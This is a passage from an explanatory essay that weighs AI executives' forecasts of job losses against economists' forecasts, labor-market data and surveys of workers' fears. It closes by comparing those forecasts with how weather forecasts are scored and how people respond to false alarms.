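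Other people's retellings changed the forecast further. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches tool to monitor jobs lost to AI systems* (2026) said Amodei had warned that all entry-level white-collar jobs could be gone in five years, when he had said half. Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, softened the forecast to "growing numbers" of entry-level workers. Puri's article appeared on November 25, 2026, so a reader who counts five years from that date gets November 2031, eighteen months after the original deadline. If reporters keep repeating "within five years," the apparent deadline will keep moving later.

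### Replies from executives, economists and the president

Other company heads drew different conclusions. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2024 that a lamplighter who could see today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. By June 2026, according to Huamani, Altman was also discussing with Senator Bernie Sanders a plan to give the public a stake in AI companies. Such a stake would matter most if the gains went mainly to the companies' owners. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta predicted in January 2025 that AI would "probably" be able to do the work of a mid-level software engineer that year, and that this would eventually reduce the need for people to write code.

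Dimon was the most confident that new jobs would appear. He said capitalist societies are good at recreating jobs, though not always in the town that lost its factory. He suggested modeling help for displaced workers on the aid that followed the North American trade agreement of the 1990s, then conceded that this aid had not worked because the benefits were too hard to get.

Many economists doubted that AI was eliminating many jobs. Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) summarizes two of their arguments, that high interest rates explain rising unemployment among graduates and that companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

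Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that AI had not had a significant impact on the US labor market. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. He also found that Claude did not handle every task in any occupation in the government's database, and that complicated work still needed people to direct the software and catch its mistakes. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," he wrote, or at least not because of AI. He acknowledged that AI could eventually automate research itself, and that standard economic models allow much more extreme outcomes if it does. His colleague Jack Clark told NPR in September that AI would get "really, really good" but reach the economy more slowly, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI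 could impact* (2026).

President Donald Trump's position on AI risks shifted several times in the fall of 2026. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*). Three weeks later he created an AI task force (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*). In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). By November 19 he was telling foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the US opposed robust regulation (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*).

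These remarks were more about catastrophe and regulation than jobs. On the economy, Trump had said in June that AI companies should talk about "giving back" to the public. People who take their cues from the president therefore heard no consistent message about AI's dangers and little about their own jobs.

### Whom people trust

Few Americans trust AI companies, which makes the people who run them less credible sources. For the Anthropic Public Record, Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution in the survey. The federal government and international bodies each got 20 percent, state and local government 19 percent, and independent experts 43 percent.

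The survey's national margin of error is 0.6 percentage points, so chance can't explain a 28-point gap. The gap is also unfavorable to the company that paid for the survey, which is a reason to believe it. But the question was about making decisions, not about forecasts. People who don't want AI companies making decisions may still believe their forecasts, just as someone may believe a tobacco company's admission that cigarettes kill without wanting it to write health policy.

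The same survey suggests that distrust of the companies doesn't stop people from worrying about jobs. Sixty-four percent of respondents were at least "somewhat" worried that AI would cause job losses, including 67 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans. It was the most common of 20 fears in every state. Respondents may have formed that fear from their own workplace or from the long history of machines replacing people, without hearing a chief executive's warning.

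It is also unclear whether a more trusted speaker would persuade more people. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, workers responded at least as strongly to a risk figure from people in similar jobs as to one they believed came from Oxford economists. But the experiment didn't include a chief executive, so it can't show how much skepticism a company's name adds.

A speaker's competence also depends on the claim being made. The head of an AI company sees new models months before the public does and knows how fast they are improving. This is good evidence about whether software will soon be able to draft a contract, but much weaker evidence about how many junior lawyers firms will hire, which depends on clients, courts and insurers. Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed for similar reasons. A listener could reasonably believe Amodei about the software and economists about employment.

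### Advertising, or a warning against interest?

Amodei told Axios that critics answer his warnings with "You're just hyping it up." He gave the interview after a day on stage promoting Anthropic's products. The claim that AI could do half of junior analysts' jobs is also a sales pitch to the employers who pay them, and investors may hear it as a revenue forecast. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that it was valued at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. That price makes sense only if AI ends up doing a great deal of paid work.

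The speaker's interest matters because it makes the warning more likely even when there is no danger. In the earlier example, the speaker would give the warning half the time when there was no danger, so hearing it raised a listener's belief in the danger from 5 percent to only 9 percent.

But Amodei's statements don't fit the pattern expected of advertising. He played down job losses to the bankers at the May 2026 event, who were the customers most likely to want software that replaces analysts. Lichtenberg suggests that Amodei may have changed his mind because of new evidence, or that the alarming message may have become too politically damaging while Anthropic was fighting a lawsuit with the Pentagon. Neither explains very well why he went back to warning of lasting job loss a month later.

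Critics also suspect AI companies of seeking rules that suit them. Anthropic supports compulsory independent testing of the most advanced models, which a large company can afford more easily than a small rival. In its economic framework, Anthropic insists that any limits on the pace of displacement apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose the market to the others. A company might ask for this to restrain its competitors or because it sincerely feared a race, and readers can't tell which from the proposal alone.

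Amodei responds that he is warning against his own interest. In 2025 he suggested a "token tax" that would send the government perhaps 3 percent of what AI companies earn each time someone uses a model, for redistribution. "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest," he said. In June 2026 he called for taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains to pay for a basic income, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

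The tax would be modest compared with the danger. Axios reported that it could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as Amodei expected, but a 3 percent tax would raise $1 trillion a year only if AI companies had annual revenue of $33 trillion, more than the US economy now produces. Proposing the tax also costs Anthropic nothing unless Congress enacts it, and a tax on every AI company would not put Anthropic at a disadvantage to its rivals.

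The warnings themselves are a better sign of sincerity than the tax. In Anthropic's survey, 71 percent of Americans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, and 47 percent put legal liability for AI companies among the three most useful measures. Frightening people about their jobs is a poor way to advertise to a public that wants regulation. Altman has a similar commercial interest but emphasizes prosperity, so that interest doesn't determine what a company head says. Agreement among several company heads should still get limited weight, because they share much of the same evidence and the same reasons to think their products matter.

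### How far the experts disagree

According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026), Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human mental abilities, within two to three years. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50 percent, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* describes a near-consensus among insiders at the top AI companies that most people will soon lose their jobs to AI.

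Outside forecasters give much later dates. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported a panel's forecasts of when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, said 2047.

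Part of the gap comes from the definitions. Because they say "every," one occupation where AI falls short postpones the date, and the 90th percentile is far above a beginner's level. To replace a graduate hire, an employer needs only software that does the graduate's tasks well enough and costs less. Even if the panel's date of 2050 is right, many entry-level jobs could therefore disappear long before then.

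*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025), the panel's first report, found that most forecasts fell far short of what company leaders were warning about. Even so, the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions.

Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the spread in forecasts came from experts disagreeing with one another, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Finding out which expert was best would therefore remove only about half of the uncertainty.

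Economists predict less unemployment than Amodei does even when they assume rapid progress in AI. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that, on the assumption that AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, economists predicted 6 percent unemployment that year. This is up from 4 percent in 2025 but well below Amodei's range.

That comparison makes the two sides look further apart than they are, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The economists also expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62.6 to 59 percent. Out of every 100 adults, about 60 had jobs in 2025 (62.6 × 0.96), and about 55.5 would have them in 2030 (59 × 0.94). If everyone who had left the labor force were still looking for work, the unemployment rate in 2030 would be

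1 − 55.5 / 62.6 ≈ 11 percent

which is inside Amodei's range. Some of those people would have retired anyway as the population aged, so 11 percent is too high as a measure of AI's effect. Still, economists who assume very rapid progress expect many more people without jobs than "6 percent" suggests. The economists simply think such progress is unlikely by 2030.

Employees of AI companies don't all share their bosses' expectations either. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* included a group of them. The median employee, like the median economist, expected large advances in AI by 2030 but only the small decline in labor force participation that an aging population would cause. This is hard to reconcile with the near-consensus TIME described, unless the insiders TIME had in mind are more senior or "soon" means after 2030.

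Anthropic's own economists span the whole range by refusing to choose. They built three scenarios for 2030, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) summarizes the results:

| Scenario | Share of the economy's tasks done with AI | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | Almost unchanged |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 4.6% |
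| Extreme | Nearly a third | +32% | Nearly 12% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range, and only barely. It assumes that AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030, nearly all of it without people, and that almost no new mental tasks appear for people to do. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better described as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible. The model also leaves out recessions, including the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less and others lose their jobs as a result. Recessions could make unemployment worse in any scenario.

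The researchers also surveyed 10,980 US adults about AI's future abilities and use, and ran the answers through the model. Typical answers implied unemployment of about 5 percent in 2030, and about one in ten respondents held views that matched the extreme scenario. The public isn't complacent, but its views are closer to the middle scenario than to Amodei's warning.

### What has happened to jobs so far

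US unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, down from the 4.3 percent the government reported in early June. But as the headline suggests, jobs weren't easy to find. Hiring had stalled, and people who had jobs were mostly keeping them.

Companies do blame AI for some layoffs. The Miami Herald put the number at nearly 55,000 for 2025. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That averages about 5,000 a month, while U.S. employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The 208,000 total is about 2 percent of the 10 million additional unemployed people that a 10 percent unemployment rate would require.

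The count could be wrong in either direction. A company that overhired may prefer to tell investors that it is modernizing, which would inflate the number. But if employers begin by not replacing people who leave, as Axios described, many lost jobs will never appear as layoffs. Goldman also estimated that data center construction had added 319,000 jobs above the usual trend, more than companies said they had cut because of AI, though a laid-off marketing writer is unlikely to get one of those new jobs.

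Job advertisements are a better test, because they should fall first. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) compared occupations with different levels of exposure before and after generative AI spread. If AI were reducing the demand for workers, advertisements should have fallen more in the more exposed occupations, and more people in them should have lost their jobs. Comparing changes instead of levels removes lasting differences between occupations, such as accountants and roofers, and the effect of any recession that hit every occupation equally.

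They found slightly fewer advertisements and slightly more job losses in exposed occupations, but chance could easily explain both differences. The estimates were precise enough to rule out anything close to mass displacement. Yet workers in their survey put the chance of losing their own job to AI within two years at one in five on average, though a very worried minority pulls that average up. As a group, workers already expected something almost as drastic as Amodei's forecast.

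Young workers are the main exception to the reassuring numbers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. Such a gap could grow large with little effect on national unemployment. If three million people of that age would normally hold the most exposed jobs, a 19 percent loss would leave 570,000 without them. Even if none found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by only about a third of a percentage point.

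Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no clear fall in the total number of employees. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which points to a generally weak labor market.

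General weakness can't easily explain the American gap, since it should have hurt young people in less exposed jobs too. Interest rates might explain it better. Software companies, whose jobs are among the most exposed to AI, hired heavily when borrowing was cheap and cut back when it became expensive. The Miami Herald cites a report that the biggest technology companies hire almost 50 percent fewer new graduates than before the pandemic. AI and interest rates may both contribute, but these comparisons can't show how much. If AI caused even part of the decline, Amodei was right about who would be hurt first.

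### Which parts have come true, and which dates are open

Amodei's warning has largely proved right about what AI can do. In an October 2026 filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*. Zuckerberg's prediction about mid-level engineers was also broadly right, if perhaps a little early. McCrory's analysis found that outside software, AI can do many of the tasks in office jobs but rarely the whole job.

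Mass unemployment has not followed so far. Nor have half of entry-level office jobs disappeared, even on the least favorable reading of the figures for young workers. The forecasts still have time to run:

| Forecast | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg: AI works as a mid-level engineer | 2025 | Broadly came true |
| Amodei: half of entry-level office jobs gone | May 2026 to May 2030 | Far from it, but open |
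| Amodei: unemployment of 10 to 20 percent | May 2026 to May 2030 | 4.0 percent, but open |
| McCrory: no noticeable rise in unemployment because of AI | July 2027 | Correct so far |
| Legg: more than a 50 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 | Open |
| Hassabis: AGI | 2028 or 2029 | Open |
| Median expert: AI beats top professionals in every office occupation | 2050 | Open |

The missing unemployment should lower belief in Amodei's forecast only slightly. Suppose a listener thought there was a 20 percent chance that mass unemployment would arrive at some point in his four-year window, and that every month was equally likely. By early December 2026 about an eighth of the window had passed. The listener's estimate should now be

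(0.20 × 7/8) / (0.20 × 7/8 + 0.80) = 0.175 / 0.975 ≈ 18 percent

A listener who had expected the losses at the very start of the window should lower the estimate by much more.

Korinek and colleagues think the quiet labor market is consistent with two different futures, one in which AI's effects stay modest and one in which a drastic change has just begun. In their model, almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so a 4 percent unemployment rate in 2026 is weak evidence of which one is under way. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two should show how quickly AI's abilities, its use and its effect on productivity are growing. A recession or another economic shock in the meantime could hide the early signs.

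## How using AI changes what workers expect

Many workers now use AI on the job, so they can judge what it can do without relying on chief executives' claims. Hartley and colleagues, who found no clear effect of AI on job advertisements, also surveyed 25,146 Americans in six quarterly waves between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked workers what they expected to happen to them. The share using generative AI at work rose to about 30 percent by early 2025, then leveled off in the mid-to-high 30s.

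On average, respondents put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20 percent. The average was 25 percent among people who used AI at work and 18 percent among those who did not. Among users of similar age, education, race and gender in the same broad occupational group, every extra ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher. That is a fairly small increase for a large difference in use, since the median user spent only five hours a week with AI.

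Workers are more divided than the averages show. About 53 percent of non-users put their risk below 5 percent, compared with 40 percent of users. One user in ten put it above 50 percent.

The 20 percent chance workers give of losing their job to AI within two years is probably not a literal forecast. In a 2024 New York Fed survey, workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason in the next year at 13 percent on average. If that risk stayed the same for a second year, the two-year chance would be about 24 percent (1 − 0.87²), and AI alone would account for most of it, which workers seem unlikely to believe. People may give a danger more weight when asked about it alone than when it appears in a list. Hartley and colleagues write that fear of AI rivals fear of job loss from all causes, but they compare a two-year figure with one-year figures.

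The seven-point gap between users and non-users is also less certain than it looks. Until the last wave, in March 2026, the researchers asked the question only of people who used AI at work. If the users' average includes earlier waves, it partly reflects a time when, according to other polls, fewer workers were worried, and the gap in March 2026 may have been wider.

### Which uses go with fear

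Hartley and colleagues split AI users into a more fearful and a less fearful half and compared how they used it. Of the more fearful, 17 percent used AI for programming and 19 percent for designing technology, compared with 13 percent of the less fearful in each case. Almost half of the less fearful used AI to write, but only a third of the more fearful did. The researchers attribute this difference to how people experience the two kinds of work. People who use AI to draft text find that it speeds up their own work, while people who watch it write code see it do the central part of their job.

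However, the researchers did not ask which tasks were central to each respondent's job. Respondents ticked boxes on a list of 35 skills, and the same skill could be a small part of one person's job and most of another's. Writing is a large part of what lawyers do, and they were among the heaviest users of AI for writing, yet those who used AI put their risk at only 11 percent. Secretaries also used it heavily for writing and put their risk at 28 percent. Software developers gave 26 percent and database administrators 12, although both groups often used AI to program. The survey reached only 26 secretaries and 22 database administrators, but the spread suggests that the occupation matters at least as much as the task. Licensing may explain some of the gap between lawyers and secretaries, since software can't get a license to practice law.

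### The fears and the job figures

To see whether the fears were coming true, Hartley and colleagues compared occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022:

outcome = occupation effect + month effect + β × (exposure × after November 2022) + error

The outcome is the number of job advertisements or the share of workers who lose their jobs each month. The coefficient β measures whether more exposed occupations began to do worse than less exposed ones after ChatGPT arrived, controlling for lasting differences between occupations and for economy-wide shocks.

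The researchers used exposure to predict the share of workers who would use AI, rather than using the actual share, because a company in trouble may push its staff to use AI so that it can manage with fewer people. Job losses would then be correlated with AI use even if the company's troubles had caused both.

A ten-point difference in expected use was associated with 2.7 percent fewer job advertisements, with an uncertainty range from a fall of about 8 percent to a small rise. The share of workers moving from a job into unemployment each month was 0.14 percentage points higher, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 0.37 points. That limit excludes mass displacement, but a monthly rate 0.37 points higher for two years would put about nine more workers in every hundred out of a job. The fears could therefore still have been partly right in the most exposed occupations.

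The test did find an effect when Hartley and colleagues replaced their exposure scores with Anthropic's. Advertisements fell by 11 percent for every ten points of expected use, far more than chance would produce. They distrust this result because Anthropic's scores draw on how people use Claude, which brings back the problem of the struggling company. The objection is fair, though a measure of real use may also be better at finding the occupations where AI does the work.

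The bigger difficulty is that the data on advertisements end in February 2025 and the data on job losses in November 2025, while workers who answered in March 2026 were forecasting the period up to March 2028. These earlier figures cannot show that the forecasts are wrong, and Hartley and colleagues say they cannot tell whether workers are foreseeing real losses or misreading their own experience.

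Fear of a layoff can change what workers do even if the layoff never comes. Hartley and colleagues cite earlier research showing that workers who expect a layoff cut their spending and look for other jobs before losing the one they have. But in the experiments that warned participants about AI, people rarely changed their plans.

### What Anthropic's own staff expect

If experience with AI raises expectations, the people who build it should expect the most, and they do. In August 2026 Anthropic put largely the same questions to the public and to its own employees. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared 1,334 staff with the same 10,980 US adults whose answers Korinek and colleagues had run through their economic model. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but not about what it would do next:

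| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |
| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

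(The two rows on people's own work cover US adults with jobs, and the row on time saved covers those who use AI at work.)

Despite these differences, people who expected AI to do more of their job also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong among Anthropic staff and other workers. Suppose that in both groups, people expect one more point of unemployment for every ten points more of their own work they expect AI to do. The average worker, who expects AI to do 28 percent of their work, and the average Anthropic employee, who expects 75 percent, would then differ by 4.7 points in the unemployment they expect, even though they reason the same way. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ in their experience of what AI can do, not in their theories of the labor market.

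This seems to conflict with the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that experts disagree mostly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast it will improve. Both can be true, since economists have detailed and competing views on how firms adopt technology and how demand responds, whereas most other people probably extrapolate from their own job. The matching relationship could also come partly from temperament, since someone gloomy about AI may give high answers to both questions. Two groups can also share a theory that is wrong. McCrory, who co-wrote the study, expected no noticeable rise in unemployment from AI by July 2027.

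If the average worker accepts that more automation of their own work means more unemployment, warnings that explain this link again will achieve little. The worker's doubt is about how much of the work AI will be able to do.

The staff's higher expectations may have several sources besides experience, including the different work they do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. An engineer there who says 75 percent and a nurse elsewhere who says 20 may both be describing their own jobs correctly.

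People also choose where to work, and someone who expected little from AI in 2023 was unlikely to apply to Anthropic. Employees may also have a financial interest in the technology's success. The survey can't separate these influences from experience. Another Anthropic survey, of Claude users in April 2026, gives some reason to doubt that experience alone is responsible. According to The Decoder, expectations about the pace of progress were "strikingly consistent" across experience levels, locations and professions. If use alone led people to expect faster progress, experienced users should have expected more than beginners.

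Anthropic ran the study and published it five weeks before going public, which matters because a workforce that expects 17 percent growth is good news for investors. The survey of the general public is the more trustworthy half of the study. Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study, explains that the polling company Morning Consult ran this survey and weighted the answers to match the US population. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September, the implied growth rate barely changed, though the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39 to 44 percent.

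The staff poll was internal and unweighted, and it offered no "don't know" option. Between 12 and 21 percent of the public chose "don't know," depending on the question, so many Americans have no forecast that a warning could contradict. The researchers left these respondents out of the percentages. If 15 percent chose "don't know" on the Nobel question, the 39 percent would be 33 percent of all adults.

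### Workers who gain from AI

Other surveys suggest a more complicated link between using AI and fearing it. For the Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Bracha, Hagler and Tang surveyed about 1,300 US household heads in December 2024 and again in December 2025. The share of workers who agreed that they were worried about losing their job to AI rose from 5 percent to just over 10 percent. When asked in the second survey about their own industry rather than workers in general, 60 percent expected AI to bring layoffs or fewer workers. The gap was widest in trade, manufacturing and transportation, where 65 percent expected this for their industry and 3 percent were worried about their own jobs.

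The researchers then looked at workers who had some contact with AI and asked how far they agreed that it had made them more productive. Fear was lowest at both extremes. Allowing for age, education, income, industry and other traits, these were the estimated chances that a worker was worried:

- 6.4 percent among those who strongly disagreed, who made up 47 percent of the sample;
- 21.2 percent among those who were neutral, 21 percent of the sample;
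- 6.1 percent among those who strongly agreed, 6 percent of the sample.

Bracha and colleagues found that workers who strongly disagreed had given AI almost none of their tasks, and they think AI hardly affects these workers' jobs. The neutral workers had given AI some of their work without gaining much. They were also the most likely to say that they had faced new and unmanageable demands since AI arrived (19 percent, compared with 9 percent of those who gained most). On this account, the workers who fear AI are those who have to use it and can't keep up.

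Few of the workers who gained most from AI were worried, but this finding comes from a very small group. Even if all 1,300 people in one survey had qualified for the analysis, the biggest gainers, at 6 percent, would have been only 78 people, about five of them worried. A few different answers would change the result. People who get a lot out of new software may also do well at work generally, and they would feel secure with or without AI.

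Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found the opposite among Claude users. Those who reported the largest speedups were more worried about displacement. People may have understood the two questions differently. A worker who feels more productive may be thinking of better reports and a grateful boss, while one whose tasks take a quarter of the time has reason to wonder whether the company needs four people to do them. The Claude users had also chosen one company's product, while the Boston Fed's sample was meant to represent the whole country.

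### Do people fear AI because they use it?

Hartley and colleagues favor an explanation they call learning by doing, in which workers discover by using AI that it could replace them. Ford gave a similar explanation for the higher translation rate among people who interact with AI often. An alternative explanation is that workers in exposed jobs both use AI more and have more to fear from it.

Suppose 500 workers in exposed occupations each estimate their risk at 29 percent, and 500 workers in other occupations each estimate theirs at 13 percent. If 300 of the exposed workers and 100 of the others use AI, and using it doesn't change their estimates, the 400 users will average 25 percent and the 600 non-users about 18 percent. Hartley and colleagues found the same gap.

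Exposure as economists measure it probably can't explain a seven-point gap. Workers in the more exposed occupations put their risk at 21 percent on average, and those in the less exposed ones put it at 16. With those figures, the same 1,000 workers would produce averages of about 20 and 18, a gap of two points. But exposure scores describe whole occupations, and workers know their own jobs better. One paralegal may spend the day summarizing documents while another interviews witnesses. When the researchers related fear to hours of use, they compared people within broad groups such as "legal occupations," which doesn't account for such differences.

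Hartley and colleagues took care to keep the effects of company struggles out of their test of advertisements and layoffs, but these may well affect the link between AI use and fear of layoffs too. If managers under pressure to cut costs tell their staff to use AI every day, the staff will use it a lot and have good reason to expect layoffs, whether or not they learn anything from the software.

Fear could also lead workers to use AI. In Aoki and colleagues' experiment, Japanese employees who read the higher estimate of job losses were more willing to use AI than those who read the lower one. Some of the heavy users in Hartley and colleagues' study may have taken up AI because they already feared falling behind.

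The surveys all compare people who chose how much AI to use, or whose employers chose for them. Only an experiment that assigns use at random can separate these explanations, and Haslberger and colleagues ran one in July 2023. Their British participants all had ChatGPT accounts and did the same three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

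Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that the ChatGPT group would fear job loss more and think worse of AI. Instead, the group saw no greater risk of losing their jobs to technology or to someone better at using it. They were also less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity and less likely to want the government to limit it.

This is good evidence that a first-hand look at AI doesn't frighten people by itself, but weak evidence about the effects of months of use. The median participant finished the whole survey in about 28 minutes. If Hartley and colleagues' figure of 3.2 points for ten hours a week were causal, half an hour a week would raise someone's estimate by about 0.16 points, which is too small for an experiment with about 500 people in each group to detect.

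The participants were also unlikely to learn much from the experiment. They already had accounts, so many had presumably tried ChatGPT before, and those told not to use it could remember what it did. Everyone got the same tasks, so a plumber and an accountant both edited an email, and neither saw ChatGPT do the main work an employer pays them for. If workers learn to fear AI by using it, their fear should be greatest when it does that work, which the experiment did not test. ChatGPT in 2023 also made mistakes that a careful reader could catch, and catching one may have reassured a worker.

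An experiment could settle whether using AI changes what workers expect. It would give randomly chosen employees an AI system for their own work for several months, and ask them and a comparison group to rate their risk from 0 to 100 at the start and end. Employers who introduce AI one department at a time could run it at little cost by choosing the order at random.

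## Weather warnings: false alarms and stated probabilities

Weather forecasters find out the next day how good their forecasts were, while the workers who told Hartley and colleagues in March 2026 how likely they were to lose their job to AI won't know how good their estimates were until 2028. The US weather service has included percentages in its public rain forecasts since the 1960s and issues thousands of storm warnings a year, so researchers can check how often the forecasters are right and what people do after a false alarm.

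### How to score a forecast

One day's weather cannot disprove a forecast of a 30 percent chance of rain, because the forecast allows for both rain and dry weather. A hundred such forecasts are easier to judge. If it rained on about 30 of those days, the forecaster was well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the stated probabilities implied. If it rained on 60, the forecaster understated the risk.

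Good calibration can still be useless. In a town where it rains every other day, a forecaster who says "50 percent" each morning is perfectly calibrated and helps nobody decide whether to take an umbrella. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a better measure in 1950. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

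Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and lower scores are better. Here are three forecasters over the same ten days, with the squared error for each day:

| Days | Weather | Says 20% or 80% | Always says 50% | Says only yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Dry | 20%: 0.04 | 0.25 | No: 0 |
| 1 | Rain | 20%: 0.64 | 0.25 | No: 1 |
| 1 | Dry | 80%: 0.64 | 0.25 | Yes: 1 |
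| 4 | Rain | 80%: 0.04 | 0.25 | Yes: 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.16** | **0.25** | **0.20** |

One forecaster gives percentages and the other says only yes or no. Both favor the same outcome each day, and both favor the wrong one on two days. The yes-or-no forecaster scores worse only because of the false certainty in those forecasts.

Exaggerating also makes the expected score worse. Suppose a forecaster thinks a storm has a 30 percent chance of hitting but announces 60 percent to get people's attention. The expected score is 0.3 × 0.4² + 0.7 × 0.6² = 0.30. An honest "30 percent" would have a better expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, and no other number does better. A forecaster with a public record can therefore expect a worse score for overstating a danger, whereas an executive who says AI "could" cause mass unemployment gets no score.

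Rare events need one more step. If a disaster strikes in 2 percent of years, someone who says "2 percent" every year will average about 0.02, which looks superb but takes no skill. Meteorologists therefore compare a forecaster's score with that of a simple rule, such as always giving the long-run average:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / simple rule's score)

In the table, the forecaster who gives percentages has a skill of 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36, and the yes-or-no forecaster has 0.20.

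### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

A good warning system can produce many false alarms. Suppose a town can salt its roads for $1,000 a night, and a freeze on untreated roads costs $6,000 in accidents. Salting pays whenever the chance of a freeze is above one in six. If the chance is 20 percent on each of ten nights, the town should salt every night, because that costs $10,000 and doing nothing would cost $12,000 on average. About eight of the ten warnings will be false alarms. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, and that may be a reasonable rate when sheltering takes half an hour and ignoring a real tornado can be fatal.

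People who hear many false alarms may ignore the warning that matters. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Among otherwise similar tornadoes, those in areas with higher ratios killed and injured more people. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths.

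Even without more skill, forecasters can reduce false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence before they issue a warning, but they then miss more tornadoes. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, this was happening in 2017, and Simmons saw merit in it because tornadoes were more likely to kill in areas with many false alarms. That evidence is only a correlation, and those areas may be more dangerous for reasons the economists could not measure.

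LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) avoid that problem with an experiment in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, after seeing a forecast of the overnight low and a recommendation from a decision aid. They paid a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. Different groups got different numbers of false alarms. The experiment had 354 participants, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

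False alarms led people to follow the advice less and make worse decisions, but the effect was moderate, and slightly lowering the number of false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of a freeze improved both compliance and decisions. One likely reason is that people count a mild night as a failure of the forecast "frost tonight," but not of "a 20 percent chance of frost," since that forecast makes a mild night the most likely result.

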